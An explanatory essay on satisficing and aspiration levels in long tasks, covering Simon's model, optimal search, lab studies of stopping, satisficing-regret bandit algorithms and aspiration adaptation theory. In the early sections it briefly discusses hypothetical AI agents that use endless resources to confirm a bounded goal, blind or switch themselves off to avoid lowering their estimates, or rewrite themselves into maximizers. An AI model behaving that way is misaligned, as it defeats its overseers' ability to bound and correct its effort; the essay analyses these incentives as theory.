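# Satisficing and aspiration levels in long, multi-step tasks

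## What does it mean to steer a long task by aspiration levels?

An agent satisfices when it takes the first option it finds that is good enough and stops looking. The agent's aspiration level is the threshold for good enough. For example, someone who wants a flat below a certain rent satisfices by signing for the first one that qualifies. Someone who maximizes would look at every flat in town and rank them.

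Aspiration levels are harder to apply to a long task than to a single choice. A person who builds a house or runs a research project makes hundreds of decisions, and most of them matter only because of what they allow or rule out later. The aspiration level might apply to the finished project, to each stage, or to every small decision, and these are not necessarily equivalent. It is also not obvious that an agent that wanted only enough on the first day will still want only enough after the five-hundredth decision.

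### Simon's proposal

Most work on this subject starts from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon attacked the "economic man" of the economics of his day, who knows what each action will lead to, can rank all the results, and can calculate which action is best. He saw no evidence that people do, or even could do, such calculations in any really complex situation.

One of the classical rules he had in mind tells the agent to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Expected utility is the average of an option's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

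EU(option) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

A coin toss for 10 or nothing has an expected utility of 5. A strict maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

In a long task, the options are policies, each of which specifies what the agent does in every situation it may reach. Even a small task with two possible actions in each of twenty situations has just over a million policies. There are more if the agent can choose at random or use its memory, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) allows both in its formal definition. A maximizer has to find the best of all these policies. Shortcuts exist, such as working backwards from the end of the task, but they require a full model of what each action can lead to.

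Simon's solution was to simplify the pay-offs so that an outcome is either satisfactory, which scores 1, or unsatisfactory, which scores 0. The agent first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set. If it finds one, it is sure of a satisfactory result without having to estimate any probabilities. There may be no such action, or more than one. If there are several, the agent can take the first it finds, since Simon noted that people usually examine alternatives one after another.

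Simon's best illustration is chess. At move 20, White has in mind some clearly won positions that might arise by move 30. White picks a move that seems to lead to one of them, then goes through Black's replies. If a reply spoils the plan, White drops the move and tries another. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows about 10^24 legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 for each position.

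Simon also borrowed a distinction from linear programming, a method for planning under fixed limits. A mobilization plan, for example, is feasible if it needs no more workers and steel than the country has. The optimal plan is the feasible one with the highest pay-off. Simon suggested treating a minimum pay-off as one more limit. A planner who finds a plan that meets every limit can then stop, without checking whether a better one exists. How much work this saves depends on the minimum. If it is set at the highest pay-off that any feasible plan can reach, finding a plan that meets it means finding the optimum. Simon knew this, and claimed the saving only for minimum pay-offs set "reasonably".

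Simon gave two replies to the objection that a sensible agent would prefer more than enough if more is on offer. The first is that offers often aren't available at the same time. Someone selling a house, for example, may have to answer each bid before the next arrives. The second is that a two-valued pay-off can be a fair approximation where extra gains soon stop mattering much. The first reply seems stronger because it explains why stopping early can make sense even for an agent that does care about the difference between enough and more.

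### Four readings of "satisficer"

Simon did not yet have the word. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, trace "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", to a later paper of his. Other writers then took the word in different directions, and by now it covers at least four kinds of agent that behave quite differently:

- (a) The agent takes the first option it examines whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.
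- (b) The agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches the aspiration level.
- (c) The agent maximizes capped utility, meaning a utility function that stops rising at the aspiration level, so that more than enough counts the same as enough.
- (d) The agent keeps the expected total inside a range, with a ceiling as well as a floor.

Reading (a) is Simon's. Reading (b) comes from the AI safety literature, where Stuart Armstrong (2011) used it in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* for an agent that makes paperclips. Armstrong set (c) aside as just another maximizer. By the definition above he was right, because (c) always picks the highest expected utility and only its utility function is unusual. Reading (d) is the design of Dima and colleagues. If its ceiling is as high as the best total the agent could expect, the ceiling has no effect and (d) becomes the same as (b), at least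 at the start of the task.

An example shows how much these readings differ. The aspiration level is 9, and exactly 9 counts as enough. The agent can choose 9 for certain, 20 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. For reading (d), the range is 9 to 11.

| Option | Expected utility | Expected capped utility | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 9 | 9 | 9 | takes it if it comes first | accepts | joint best | accepts |
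| Certain 20 | 20 | 9 | takes it if it comes first | accepts | joint best | rejects |
| 10% chance of 100 | 10 | 0.9 | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |

An ordinary maximizer takes the 20. So does the agent in (a), if it happens to look there first, and the agent in (c) might as well, since it has no reason to prefer either certain option. Only (d) turns the 20 down for being too much. (Dima and colleagues let the agent randomize, so it could still take the 20 some of the time. Mixed with the certain 9, the 20 can have a probability of up to 2 in 11 before the expected total passes 11.)

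If the prize in the gamble rises from 100 to 1,000, the gamble's expected utility rises to 100 and the maximizer switches to it. The agent in (d) now rejects the gamble. Nothing changes for the other three.

Readings (a) and (c) agree about the gamble here, but for different reasons. The agent in (a) rules out an option if it has even one bad possible outcome, however unlikely, while the agent in (c) weighs that outcome by its probability. If both are offered a choice between a certain 8 and a 99.9% chance of 100, the agent in (c) takes the gamble, which has an expected capped utility of 8.991. The agent in (a) rejects both options and keeps searching.

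Agents (b) and (c) differ in the order of two operations. A commenter on Armstrong's post wrote them as min(E[paperclips], 9) and E[min(paperclips, 9)], where E is the expected value and min picks the smaller of two numbers. The first formula averages the outcomes and then caps the result, while the second caps each outcome before averaging. For the 10% gamble, they give 9 and 0.9. The commenter's own example was a 10^-100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips. Its expected value is 10, so agent (b) accepts a plan that will almost certainly produce nothing, while agent (c) assigns it almost no value. The second formula never gives more than the first, and the two are equal only when all possible outcomes lie on the same side of the cap.

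The definitions describe agents that behave differently, since one takes the 10^-100 gamble and the other refuses it. Armstrong, replying to another critic, called the choice between the definitions a matter of words, which is fair if the question is only about labels.

An example from Reverdy and colleagues suggests that accepting such gambles is not always a mistake. An animal needs a minimum amount of food each day and makes many small foraging decisions to get it. Only the day's total matters, so a threshold on the average reward per decision is sensible, and a few empty patches do no harm. If the animal must instead get enough from each decision, it needs a threshold on the reward it actually gets and a required probability of reaching it. Long tasks contain both kinds of step, so reading (b) is reasonable where many small, independent results add up, but reckless where a single result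 decides the project.

### Why a capped target can still lead to endless checking

The weakness of (c) shows up when the agent has to act without being sure that it has reached the level. After that comparison, (c) may look like the cautious choice because it refuses long shots and has nothing more to gain above the level.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron, to explain the problem. The broom's score is bounded, because a full cauldron is worth a fixed amount and extra buckets earn nothing. But the broom maximizes its expected score, so if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to push the probability a little higher. It fetches more water because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly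 above the brim.

At level 9, suppose the agent has made its nine units and is 99.9% sure of it, and that if it is wrong it has nothing. Its expected capped utility is 8.991. A recount that would find and repair nine out of ten such failures raises the probability to 99.99% and the expected capped utility to 8.9991. The gain is only 0.0081, but a maximizer will recount for any gain, however small. The next recount adds 0.00081, and the one after that 0.000081. The gains never reach zero, so capping the utility doesn't limit how much effort the agent will put into recounting.

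The agent also isn't indifferent between making 9 and making 20 once things can go wrong, because extra units protect against a miscount or a few defective ones. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the same argument for an agent whose only goal is ten paperclips. Becoming more certain that there are ten is always worth more to that agent than stopping.

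"Always" is too strong, though, because the argument assumes that checking uses up nothing the agent's utility function counts. If each recount lowers utility by 0.001, the agent in the example does one and stops, because a second would gain less than that. *Superintelligence 12* also mentions short time horizons, which make large investments less worthwhile. But whoever writes the utility function has to think of everything the agent might use up and include it. Soares's first complaint about the broom was that Mickey's score left out most of what Mickey cared about.

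The agent in (b) doesn't have this incentive. With a target of 9, Armstrong's paperclip maker can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't need to "obsessively count" them, as he put it. But (b) doesn't require it to stop. A plan that includes a thousand recounts also reaches the level, so the agent accepts that plan too and needs a further rule to choose between them. Reading (d) leaves a similar choice open, which Dima and colleagues see as an advantage because a designer can use safety criteria to make it.

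Reading (a) has a different problem with uncertainty. If every action could result in a miscount, then no action has only satisfactory outcomes, and the search never ends. Simon's chess player avoids this problem because the whole board is visible. Elsewhere, the agent has to ignore some possibilities as too remote. Reverdy and colleagues studied a version of this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. An agent that must be certain its option is satisfactory never stops exploring, but one that accepts a fixed level of confidence short of certainty stops after a finite time.

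### From one choice to many

Simon's model is mostly about single choices, as he acknowledged. He saw that when earlier choices affect later pay-offs, finding the optimum would require the agent to pick a strategy for the whole sequence at the outset, which brings back all the computation he wanted to avoid. As a compromise, he suggested judging each step by both its immediate pay-off and the position in which it leaves the agent. He did not work out whether doing this at every step leads to a satisfactory overall result.

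Stability is also a problem, because an agent that fits one of the four readings at the start may not fit it many steps later. Adding a clause that says "stay satisfied" isn't enough to fix this. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered requiring an agent of type (b) never to let its expected utility fall below the level again. The agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, because then no bad news would arrive to lower its estimate.

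Success is one of several things that could push a satisficer towards maximizing as a task goes on. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. If the level rises until it lies between the best option and the second best, only the best one meets it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) places the aspiration level there in a bandit task, where satisficing and optimizing then coincide.

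Armstrong argued that an agent that can rewrite its own code may find that the easiest way to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximizer.

Competition could make satisficers rare even if none of them ever raised its aspirations or changed its decision rule. A firm that settles for enough profit may lose its market to one that doesn't, and if this happens often enough, few satisficers will be left. Simon touched on this in a footnote, remarking that one might judge an organism's way of choosing by its survival value.

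## When should a searcher stop looking for something better?

Simon illustrated search with a house sale. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and sets an acceptance price each morning. If any offers that day are above it, the seller takes the highest. Otherwise, the seller keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. This looks like a clear case of satisficing, because the seller takes a good-enough offer without waiting to see next week's offers.

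In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance prices that maximize the expected sale price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is on each day. Each day's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by keeping the house that day and setting all later prices optimally, since waiting is better only when the offer is below that amount. To calculate these prices, the seller picks a last day on which the house is certain to sell and works backwards.

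Suppose a seller receives one offer a day for five days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and has to take whatever comes on day five. The last offer will average $15,000, so that is the lowest offer worth accepting on day four. A seller who waits on day three has an even chance of a day-four offer above $15,000, which would average $17,500, and otherwise expects $15,000 on day five. The day-three threshold is therefore $16,250. The same calculation gives about $16,950 for day two and $17,420 for day one. The threshold falls every day, even though the seller's goal and the range of offers stay the same.

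Simon doubted that real sellers do this, because it requires almost complete information about future offers. He expected them to start with a high price and adjust it in response to offers until they accept one, without calculating any probabilities.

### What one more search is worth

Simon's seller pays nothing to wait, and only the deadline forces a sale. Most searches cost something each time, such as a fee or a day's work. Let c be the cost of one more search and X the value of whatever it turns up. A searcher who already has an offer worth r gains X − r if the new offer is better, and gains nothing if it is worse, because the old offer is still there. Searching again pays as long as the average gain is more than c. The reservation value is the r at which the two are equal:

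c = E[max(X − r, 0)]

If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the next one beats r with probability 1 − r, and the average margin when it does is (1 − r)/2. The expected gain is therefore (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to c = 0.02 gives (1 − r)² = 0.04, so r = 0.8.

A searcher with this threshold accepts one offer in five, so it needs five searches on average, at a total cost of 0.10. The offers it accepts average 0.90, which leaves 0.80 after search costs. This equals the threshold because, as Weitzman (1979) explained in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, when there is an endless supply of identical opportunities, the threshold (or reservation value) is also the expected value of searching optimally. The searcher is therefore following Simon's rule for the house, with a search cost in place of a deadline. It accepts an offer if the offer beats what it can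 expect from continuing.

Other thresholds do worse, but by very different amounts:

| Aspiration level | Average number of searches | Average accepted offer | Total search cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
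| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

Setting the level 0.2 too low loses no more value than setting it 0.1 too high. At 0.95 the searcher loses more than a quarter of the achievable value, and above about 0.98 searching uses up more value than the accepted offer provides. This is because the number of searches grows without limit as the level approaches 1, while the value of the accepted offer rises only towards 1. A searcher who isn't sure where to set the level should therefore probably err on the low side, though not so far as to accept the first offer regardless of its value. The exact figures depend on how the offers are distributed.

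### Why stopping early does not identify a satisficer

The maximizer in this example behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8. Both reject 0.79, and both accept 0.81 and stop searching. Anyone whose search takes time, effort or money will eventually stop at "good enough", so stopping there is weak evidence of which kind of agent it is.

To tell a maximizer from a satisficer with the same threshold, an observer has to change the circumstances. If the cost of a search rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the maximizer's threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.6. If the cost falls to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9. A satisficer whose threshold is set by its needs, such as a rent it can afford, stays at 0.8 either way. If both learn that offers now range from 0 to 2, a maximizer with a search cost of 0.02 rejects anything below about 1.72, while the satisficer still takes 0.81.

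The test distinguishes the two less clearly if the satisficer's aspirations change with its results, because a hard search will then lower its level too. Timing might still help tell them apart, because the maximizer changes its threshold as soon as it learns of the new cost, before it sees any offers. A satisficer that learns only from results won't lower its level until it has had poor ones.

Simon considered whether satisficing is just maximizing with the search costs included. He wrote that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if an organism could measure its pay-offs and search costs in the same units, but his central argument was that organisms generally don't know these costs. The formula for r also requires the whole distribution of offers above r, which itself takes a search to find out. A satisficer can start without knowing the costs or the distribution, but it has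 no assurance that its level is near the right one, and the table shows how much that can matter.

### When the options differ

So far, all the options in a search have come from the same pool. In a real project, one option may be dependable and another a gamble, so the searcher also has to decide where to look first. Weitzman solved a version of this problem in which a searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost, delay and known distribution of rewards, and she can keep only one reward. She does best by calculating a reservation value for each box separately, using the formula above with an adjustment for delay. She then opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value, and stops once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

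In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one of them:

- Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing.

At an interest rate of 10% per period, the department should start with omega, because omega's reservation value is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8. This is true even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and is worth 55.5 on its own, compared with 19.7 for omega. Starting with omega gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for alpha. If omega succeeds, the search is over, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Bad outcomes hardly count against a box when the searcher can fall back on another one, so the rule favors trying long shots early.

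A satisficer would probably choose differently. At an aspiration level of 50, both of alpha's possible savings are satisfactory, so an agent following Simon's rule can develop alpha and stop, without knowing any of the probabilities. That is worth 55.5, less than one unit below the optimum. An agent's search order is therefore another clue to whether it is satisficing or optimizing. Falling standards are a poor clue, because Pandora's threshold also drops as she works through the boxes, starting with the most promising.

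Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". It assumes, among other things, that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, that there is no binding deadline, and that no rewards arrive before the search ends. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, changed only one assumption, letting the searcher take a box without opening it, and found that this could change both the order of search and the stopping rule. Long projects break several of the assumptions at once. In most projects, what a team learns from one part changes what it expects from the rest. Without the simple rule, a maximizer has to work through the possible sequences, which Weitzman thought unwieldy for more than a very small number of boxes.

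### How people stop

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested how people search when they can see all the options but evaluating them takes effort. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. The simple amounts had three operations and the complex ones had seven. The values came from a distribution with a mean of about $4 and a maximum of $35, and the students saw a graph of it beforehand.

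In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the maximum. With 40 complex options, they missed it 65% of the time.

These final choices don't show why the students missed the best option. Someone who ends up with $12 when $20 was available may have stopped early or added wrongly. If the order of search is unknown and can vary, almost any pattern of final choices is compatible with satisficing. So Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 students, who could change their selection at any time during a round of up to two minutes. The computer paid out whatever the student had selected at a random moment, which the student learned only afterwards. This gave students a reason to always keep the best option found so far selected, so their changes of selection recorded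 their search.

Most students searched one option at a time. For almost 70% of them, more than nine in ten changes were consistent with moving only to a higher amount, and 68 of the 76 did clearly better on this measure than random switching would. The researchers then estimated, for each type of round, the value at which these 68 students stopped:

| Number of options | Stopping value, simple sums | Stopping value, complex sums | Best option missed, simple | Best option missed, complex |
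|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 | 11% | 47% |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 | 26% | 59% |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 | 38% | 81% |

A fixed threshold correctly described about 86% of the students' decisions to stop or keep searching when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complex, compared with 50% for guessing. They didn't seem to search for a fixed time, since those who found a high amount right away stopped quickly. Arithmetic mistakes don't explain the results either. A model in which students examined every option but miscalculated predicted that they would miss the best of 40 complex options 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

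Dean (2017), in lecture slides on behavioral economics, lists two signs of satisficing in search data. The searcher chooses the last option examined, unless they have seen every option, and is more likely to stop when the best option so far is better. These signs are good evidence that the searcher is using a threshold rather than deciding in advance to look at, say, ten options. But they don't distinguish a satisficer from Weitzman's maximizer, who also uses a threshold.

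The students lowered their thresholds when the sums were harder, as a maximizer would when search costs rise. But they also raised them when there were more options, even though the optimal threshold doesn't depend on the number of options. In the standard version, the estimated thresholds for simple sums were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. For both thresholds to be optimal for someone who cares only about expected money, working out one sum would have to cost about 32 cents with 10 options and 6 cents with 40, although the sums were equally hard.

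Because the payment moment was random, further search became less likely to affect the payment as a round went on, so a maximizer's threshold should have fallen. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students' thresholds did. They suggested that the students were using a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many settings, which was Simon's original idea.

But people don't always hold their thresholds steady. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011) gave subjects a search task in which the earnings-maximizing threshold stayed constant, yet the lowest wage subjects would accept fell sharply over time. One explanation the researchers examined was that subjects reacted to search costs they had already incurred, which a maximizer would ignore. In the other experiment, people held their thresholds steady even though the optimal threshold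 fell. Together, the results count against exact maximizing, but they don't point to a single form of satisficing.

### Repeated choices with unknown averages

House sellers and Pandora stop once and are done. In a bandit problem the agent goes on choosing, and each choice pays something. Researchers usually score the agent by its regret, the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best option. With T choices,

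regret = sum over all T choices of (average reward of the best option − average reward of the chosen option)

Satisficing regret replaces the best option with a target S and ignores any surplus:

satisficing regret = sum over all T choices of max(S − average reward of the chosen option, 0)

If four options have average rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the target is 0.5, each choice of the 0.6 option adds 0.2 to ordinary regret and nothing to satisficing regret. A surplus doesn't offset an earlier shortfall, so an agent that alternates between the 0.8 and 0.4 options adds 0.1 to satisficing regret with every second choice, even though its average of 0.6 is above the target.

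The two scores reward different behavior over a long run. A learner that wants the best option can never quite rule out that another one is better, so it keeps going back to check, and some of those checks fall below the target. A learner that wants only S can stop checking once it is confident that it has found an option that reaches S. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025 and have since expanded, built an algorithm called SELECT on this idea. It works in rounds:

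1. Run an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm for a while, then pick one of its choices at random as a candidate.
2. Try the candidate a set number of times to get a reasonable estimate of its average.
3. Stay with it for as long as a cautious lower estimate of its average is at least S. If the estimate drops below S, start a new and longer round.

SELECT is a satisficer with a maximizing algorithm inside it, and the threshold test determines when the maximizing stops. If some option's average is strictly above the target S, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. With K options, that limit is roughly K divided by the gap between the best option's average and S. Shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the limit about ten times larger so, as in the house sale, aiming just below the best available option can lead to larger losses. Feng and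 colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. If the target is out of reach, SELECT does about as well on ordinary regret as the algorithm inside it.

In a simulation with the four options above and a target of 0.7, SELECT's satisficing regret had almost stopped growing after 2,500 choices, while the regret of Thompson sampling, a standard method for finding the best option, kept growing. But only the 0.8 option meets the target, so the simulation tested finding the best option with the target as a hint about its value. It doesn't show an agent settling for a worse option when a better one is available.

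An algorithm with a low average shortfall can also have a few very bad runs. Feng and colleagues showed that SELECT has this problem and designed a variant that makes large shortfalls much rarer but has a higher upper limit on the average shortfall. The trade-off is much worse for ordinary regret, because if an algorithm makes very bad runs this rare, its average regret must grow far faster with the length of the task.

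These guarantees assume that the options never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, showed that a single change at an unknown time is enough to break them. In their hard case, one option is above the target and the other is below, and at some point they swap. The agent has to notice that its option has fallen below the target and then gather enough evidence for the other one. Satisficing regret then grows in proportion to L log T, where L is the number of stable periods and T is the number of choices. With L fixed, going from a thousand choices to a million only about doubles it. If the agent knew when the changes would come, it could start again each time, and the log T factor would disappear. The factor also disappears if one option stays above the target throughout and no option ever drops from above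 to below. A satisficer in a changing environment therefore has to keep checking its choice, but the extra checking adds fairly little regret.

Limited resources cause a different problem. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) studies agents that use up a budget with each choice, such as a cloud operator who needs 99% availability every week from a fixed amount of computing. An agent may find a mix of options that reaches the target and stays within the budget on average, but still run out early through bad luck. After that, it earns nothing and falls short by the full target every time. The paper's algorithm holds back part of the budget to guard against this. This keeps expected satisficing regret below a fixed limit, as long as the budget grows in proportion to the length of the task and is large enough to do somewhat better than the target.

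Not every satisficing rule copes well with a target it can't reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* analyzes a simple one that scores each option as follows and always picks the highest score:

score = (share of past choices that went to this option) × (its average reward so far − aspiration level)

When no option reaches the level, all scores are negative, and rarely tried options have the scores closest to zero. This is useful at first because it pushes the agent to explore. But suppose the level is 0.9 and the only two options average 0.75 and 0.5. The agent keeps switching between them in a way that equalizes their scores, and gives about 27% of its choices to the worse option for as long as the task lasts. With a level of 0.7, it would settle on the better one.

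### Is it reasonable to take the worse of two known options?

In 1984 the philosopher Philip Pettit objected that a person has no reason to choose an option over one they know is better. Suppose the house seller has two offers at once, for $16,000 and $25,000, and takes the $16,000. "It was good enough" doesn't explain this choice, because $25,000 is also good enough and the seller agrees that it is better.

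Simon had anticipated the objection in 1955, using these same two prices. He replied that the offers may not arrive together and that the extra money may add little. Neither reply gives the seller a reason to prefer $16,000 when both offers are open, though the second would make the mistake a small one. But Simon's seller doesn't do what Pettit objects to, because on a day with several acceptable offers, the seller takes the highest. The seller may still miss a better offer by not waiting, which search costs or ignorance can justify.

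Pettit's objection is much stronger against an agent that compares two options and then picks the worse one, or has no preference between them. Such an agent needs a reason why more isn't better, and it may have one, for example if a very large result tends to have side effects that the agent's score leaves out. But then the option with the higher score isn't the better one, and the agent isn't knowingly taking less.

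Satisficing algorithms differ in whether they can pass over a better-looking option for a worse one. One that Zhang and colleagues use avoids this whenever any option reaches the target, by playing the option with the highest average so far. The scoring rule above can favor the worse option. Suppose the level is 0.7 and the agent has chosen one option 9,000 times, with an average of 0.75, and another 1,000 times, with an average of 0.95. The scores are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the agent stays with the first option, even though 1,000 trials leave little doubt that the second is better. Both options have zero satisficing regret, so an agent that minimizes only that measure has no reason to prefer either.

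## How can several targets be managed without a single score?

The house seller, Pandora and bandit examples each involved one quantity, but most long tasks involve several. A builder has to stay within budget, meet a deadline and make a roof that doesn't leak. A maximizer has to combine such goals into one utility function, which means deciding how much money a week's delay is worth. Simon's 1955 model can avoid this by treating each requirement as a separate limit. A year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, he described an organism that meets several needs throughout its life without weighing one against another.

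### An organism with several needs

The organism lives in a maze of branching paths, with food at a few randomly scattered branch points. It can see a few moves ahead and store enough energy for a limited number of moves. When its energy falls to a trigger level, it explores until it sees food, then goes to eat it. Otherwise it rests. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* treats the trigger as the organism's aspiration level.

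Four numbers determine whether it reaches its next meal in time:

- p is the share of branch points that have food.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each point.
- v is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- H is the number of moves it can make, once it starts looking, before it starves.

Each move brings d^v new points into view at the edge of what the organism can see. Food at that edge is v moves away, so the organism has to spot some within its first H − v moves. If food is rare enough to ignore what was in view at the start, then

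probability of starving before the next meal = (1 − p)^(d^v × (H − v))

Suppose that one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead and starves after 103 moves. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, which gives it about a 9.5% chance of spotting food. In 100 moves it sees 100,000 new points, and the chance that none has food is about 1 in 22,000. Storing energy for another 33 moves would cut the risk to about 1 in 600,000. Seeing one move further instead would cut it to about 1 in 10^43, because each move would reveal ten times as many points. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision is important where resources are rare.

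These risks are for a single meal. Over 10,000 meals, an organism with a 1 in 22,000 risk each time has more than a one in three chance of starving. With the extra storage, the chance is below 2%.

Suppose that the organism also needs water, which has its own store and its own trigger. Usually only one store is low, and the organism looks for whatever is missing. But if both are low and looking for water delays the search for food by 30 moves, the risk of starving rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 1,100. To make up for the delay, the organism can start looking for food 30 moves earlier, provided that it can store enough energy, and it doesn't have to work out how much water a meal is worth.

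This is roughly why Simon thought the organism needed no utility function. A full store can't take any more, and no amount of water makes up for a lack of food, so the organism doesn't need an exchange rate between the two. It only has to notice which store is low. But the argument assumes that the organism has time to spare. If finding food and water takes longer than it has, it must neglect one of them, and the triggers give it no way to choose. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's account, and in this example the organism's survival depends on how rich the maze is.

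Simon later turned the maze into a short story, which Club Troppo's *a short story by herbert simon* (2020) reprints from his autobiography. Hugo lives alone in a castle full of one-way glass doors, through which he can see five or six rooms ahead. When he is hungry, he walks until he sees a table with food on it and eats whatever is there. He searches for about three hours a day, which leaves him ten for wandering and daydreaming. Then he develops a taste for white bread and ripe olives, and later for certain murals on the walls he walks past. He ends up keeping a scorecard, with 10 or 15 points for each favorite food, a bonus for foods he hasn't had lately, and a large negative score for a dull meal he had to eat because he was hungry. He walks twenty or thirty miles a day, but his scores go down.

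Much of the damage in the story came from Hugo's pickiness rather than the scorecard, because searching for his preferred foods already took up almost all his waking time before he started keeping score. But the scorecard does change how he judges a meal, since a dinner that would once have ended his search now counts as a loss.

### Aspiration adaptation

A company has no built-in trigger like hunger for goals such as market share, so it has to choose its own targets, often without knowing which combinations it can reach. In 1962, the German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed a procedure for this called aspiration adaptation theory. Selten explained it with two goals, such as profit and market share, in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011).

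The agent has several goal variables and no exchange rate between them. Each goal has a scale of possible targets, called partial aspiration levels, and choosing one target for each goal gives a point on a grid. A point is feasible if some plan meets all its targets at once. The agent doesn't know in advance which points are feasible, but it can check any particular point. It also has an urgency order, which determines which target to raise first, and a retreat variable, which is the target to lower if the current point is infeasible. Both can differ from point to point.

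The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Start with a target for every goal, perhaps those from the last period.
2. If no plan can meet them all, lower the retreat variable one step at a time until one can.
3. Try to raise the most urgent target by one step. If that is infeasible, try the next most urgent.
4. After each successful raise, repeat step 3 from the new point. When no target can go up, stop and carry out the plan.

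At any moment this agent is close to reading (a), because it accepts a plan that meets every target. But once it has such a plan, it keeps raising its targets a little until it can't meet them. With only one goal, it would reach the highest feasible level, as a maximizer would.

The procedure needs little information. Five goals with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, but an agent that starts with every target at its lowest level needs at most 45 feasibility checks to finish raising them. It must remember which raises have failed, because a raise that was infeasible stays infeasible when the other targets are higher.

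Selten argued against utility functions on the grounds that checking a set of preferences or probability judgments for consistency is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. He concluded that people can't be the decision makers that standard theory describes. That seems too quick, since a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most of the cases people meet. A stronger argument for Selten's theory is that some agents have no exchange rate between their goals and still have to act.

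### Where the climb ends

Suppose a company has targets for annual profit, in millions, and for market share. In the grid below, "yes" marks a feasible combination, and "end" marks a feasible combination where the company can't raise either target.

| Market share | Profit 1 | Profit 2 | Profit 3 | Profit 4 | Profit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | end | no | no | no | no |
| 40% | yes | yes | end | no | no |
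| 30% | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 20% | yes | yes | yes | end | no |
| 10% | yes | yes | yes | yes | end |

The company starts with a profit of 2 and a market share of 20%, and profit is more urgent. It raises its profit target to 3 and then to 4. It can't reach 5, and it can't reach a 30% share while keeping a profit of 4, so it stops at a profit of 4 and a share of 20% after four checks. If market share is more urgent, the company first raises its share target to 40%, finds that it can't reach 50%, and then raises its profit target to 3. It stops at a profit of 3 and a share of 40%.

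The result also depends on the starting point. When profit is more urgent, a company that starts at a profit of 1 and a share of 40% also stops at 3 and 40%, rather than at 4 and 20%. A company that starts too high, at a profit of 5 and a share of 30%, has to retreat. If profit is the retreat variable, it drops to 3, which is feasible, and the company can then raise its share to 40%. If market share is the retreat variable, the company keeps its profit of 5 and ends with a share of 10%.

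Philip Pettit's objection to taking a known worse option doesn't apply at any of these end points. Moving from one to another always means giving up some profit or market share, so nothing on the grid is plainly better. The agent lacks a context-invariant objective, meaning one fixed ranking of outcomes that governs every choice. Two companies with the same options and the same urgency order can reach different end points because they started from different combinations, whereas a maximizer with a strict ranking would choose the same combination from any starting point.

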